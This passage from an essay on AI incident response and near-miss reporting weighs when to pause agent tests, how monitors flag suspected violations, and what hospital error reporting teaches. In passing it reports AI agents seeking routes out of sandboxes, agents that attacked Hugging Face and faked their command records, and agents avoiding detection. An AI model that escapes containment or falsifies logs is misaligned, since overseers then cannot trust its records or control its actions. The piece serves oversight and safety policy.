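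The two decisions also need different amounts of certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing a test costs $5,000 and prevents $1 million of damage if the alarm is real. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.5%, so staff should pause even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. But a 1% chance would be too low to justify announcing a loss of control or fining a company for one.

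Some systems already act on a suspected violation without treating it as confirmed. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company's monitor can stop a conversation when it identifies a potential problem, but that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. For hacking tests, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the summer's incidents, similarly recommends that even when a violation is only suspected, the laboratory and its outside testers follow a procedure agreed in advance for pausing, notifying people, containing the agent and preserving evidence.

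A rule that required a pause for any suspected route out of the sandbox might have changed the outcome at OpenAI, where on-call staff misjudged how serious the activity was and let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. Under that rule, they would not have had to make the judgement.

A written procedure isn't enough. The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in April and June 2025 on a fast-moving loss of control at an AI laboratory, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. RAND has run exercises in which participants play the US president's senior security advisers. Each scenario is both an acute crisis and a sign of how AI is developing, so players have to interpret the event as well as respond to it.

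Keeping the decision to pause separate from the decision to record a loss of control also means staff will act sooner, because a pause then commits them only to an investigation. If every emergency pause were automatically recorded as a loss of control, they would have a reason not to pause.

### Does near-miss reporting improve safety?

The tiered rule depends on people learning from the minor events they record. As Bouke notes, the UN's scientific panel has called for AI incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Hospitals have collected reports of errors and near misses for decades, but their experience is less encouraging than the comparison suggests.

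After one emergency department introduced its own reporting tool, physicians' reports rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012, according to *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*. The study describes the increase as a sign of a better safety culture. But it also finds it very difficult to assess whether patients fared any better, so the increase is not evidence that the department became safer.

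*Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) argues that patient numbers and reporting culture distort simple counts of incident reports, so managers can't tell whether a rise means that safety is deteriorating or that staff are reporting more. This ambiguity matters most when outsiders use the counts to judge an organisation. English regulators, for example, have used incident reports to assess hospital safety (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*). An AI developer that expected the same treatment would have a reason to log fewer incidents.

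Many near misses in hospitals go unreported, so they never reach the reviewers they might overwhelm. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, found that 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the previous year. Only 478 of those nurses, or 31%, had formally reported one. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* lists punitive workplaces, heavy workloads and a lack of feedback among the reasons that staff don't report.

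The reports that do arrive may not receive much attention. *Incident reporting systems* compared two divisions of a hospital. In one, general medicine, individual nurse leaders analysed the reports, often focusing on the person who had made the mistake, and the staff who filed them rarely heard back. Analysis was the bottleneck there, and more reports would have made it worse. *Duke Surgery Patient Safety* also found in 2007 that existing systems were often inadequate for reviewing the data they collected.

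This evidence doesn't establish that near-miss reporting reduces harm, and it gives good reason to doubt that collecting reports is useful by itself. But the case for logging is stronger with AI agents, because software can record their actions automatically, whereas a tired nurse has to decide to fill in a form. Anthropic's search also shows that another model can do most of the first reading. METR found that none of the agents in its collection of incidents had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That may not last, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked records of their commands, so the log should be kept somewhere the agent can't write to.

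People still have to choose which logged events to report, and they can use criteria other than duration. METR scores each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to avoid detection, regardless of how long the episode lasted. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* was published on 16 September with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. It treats tracking, investigating and disclosing as separate steps. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what moves from one step to the next.

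Anyone who publishes totals from such logs should also publish the number of runs they cover. If a developer logs 10 crossings in a million runs one year and 30 in six million the next, the count has tripled but the rate has halved. Even the rate could mislead if the developer improved its monitoring in between, because it would then catch crossings it used to miss.
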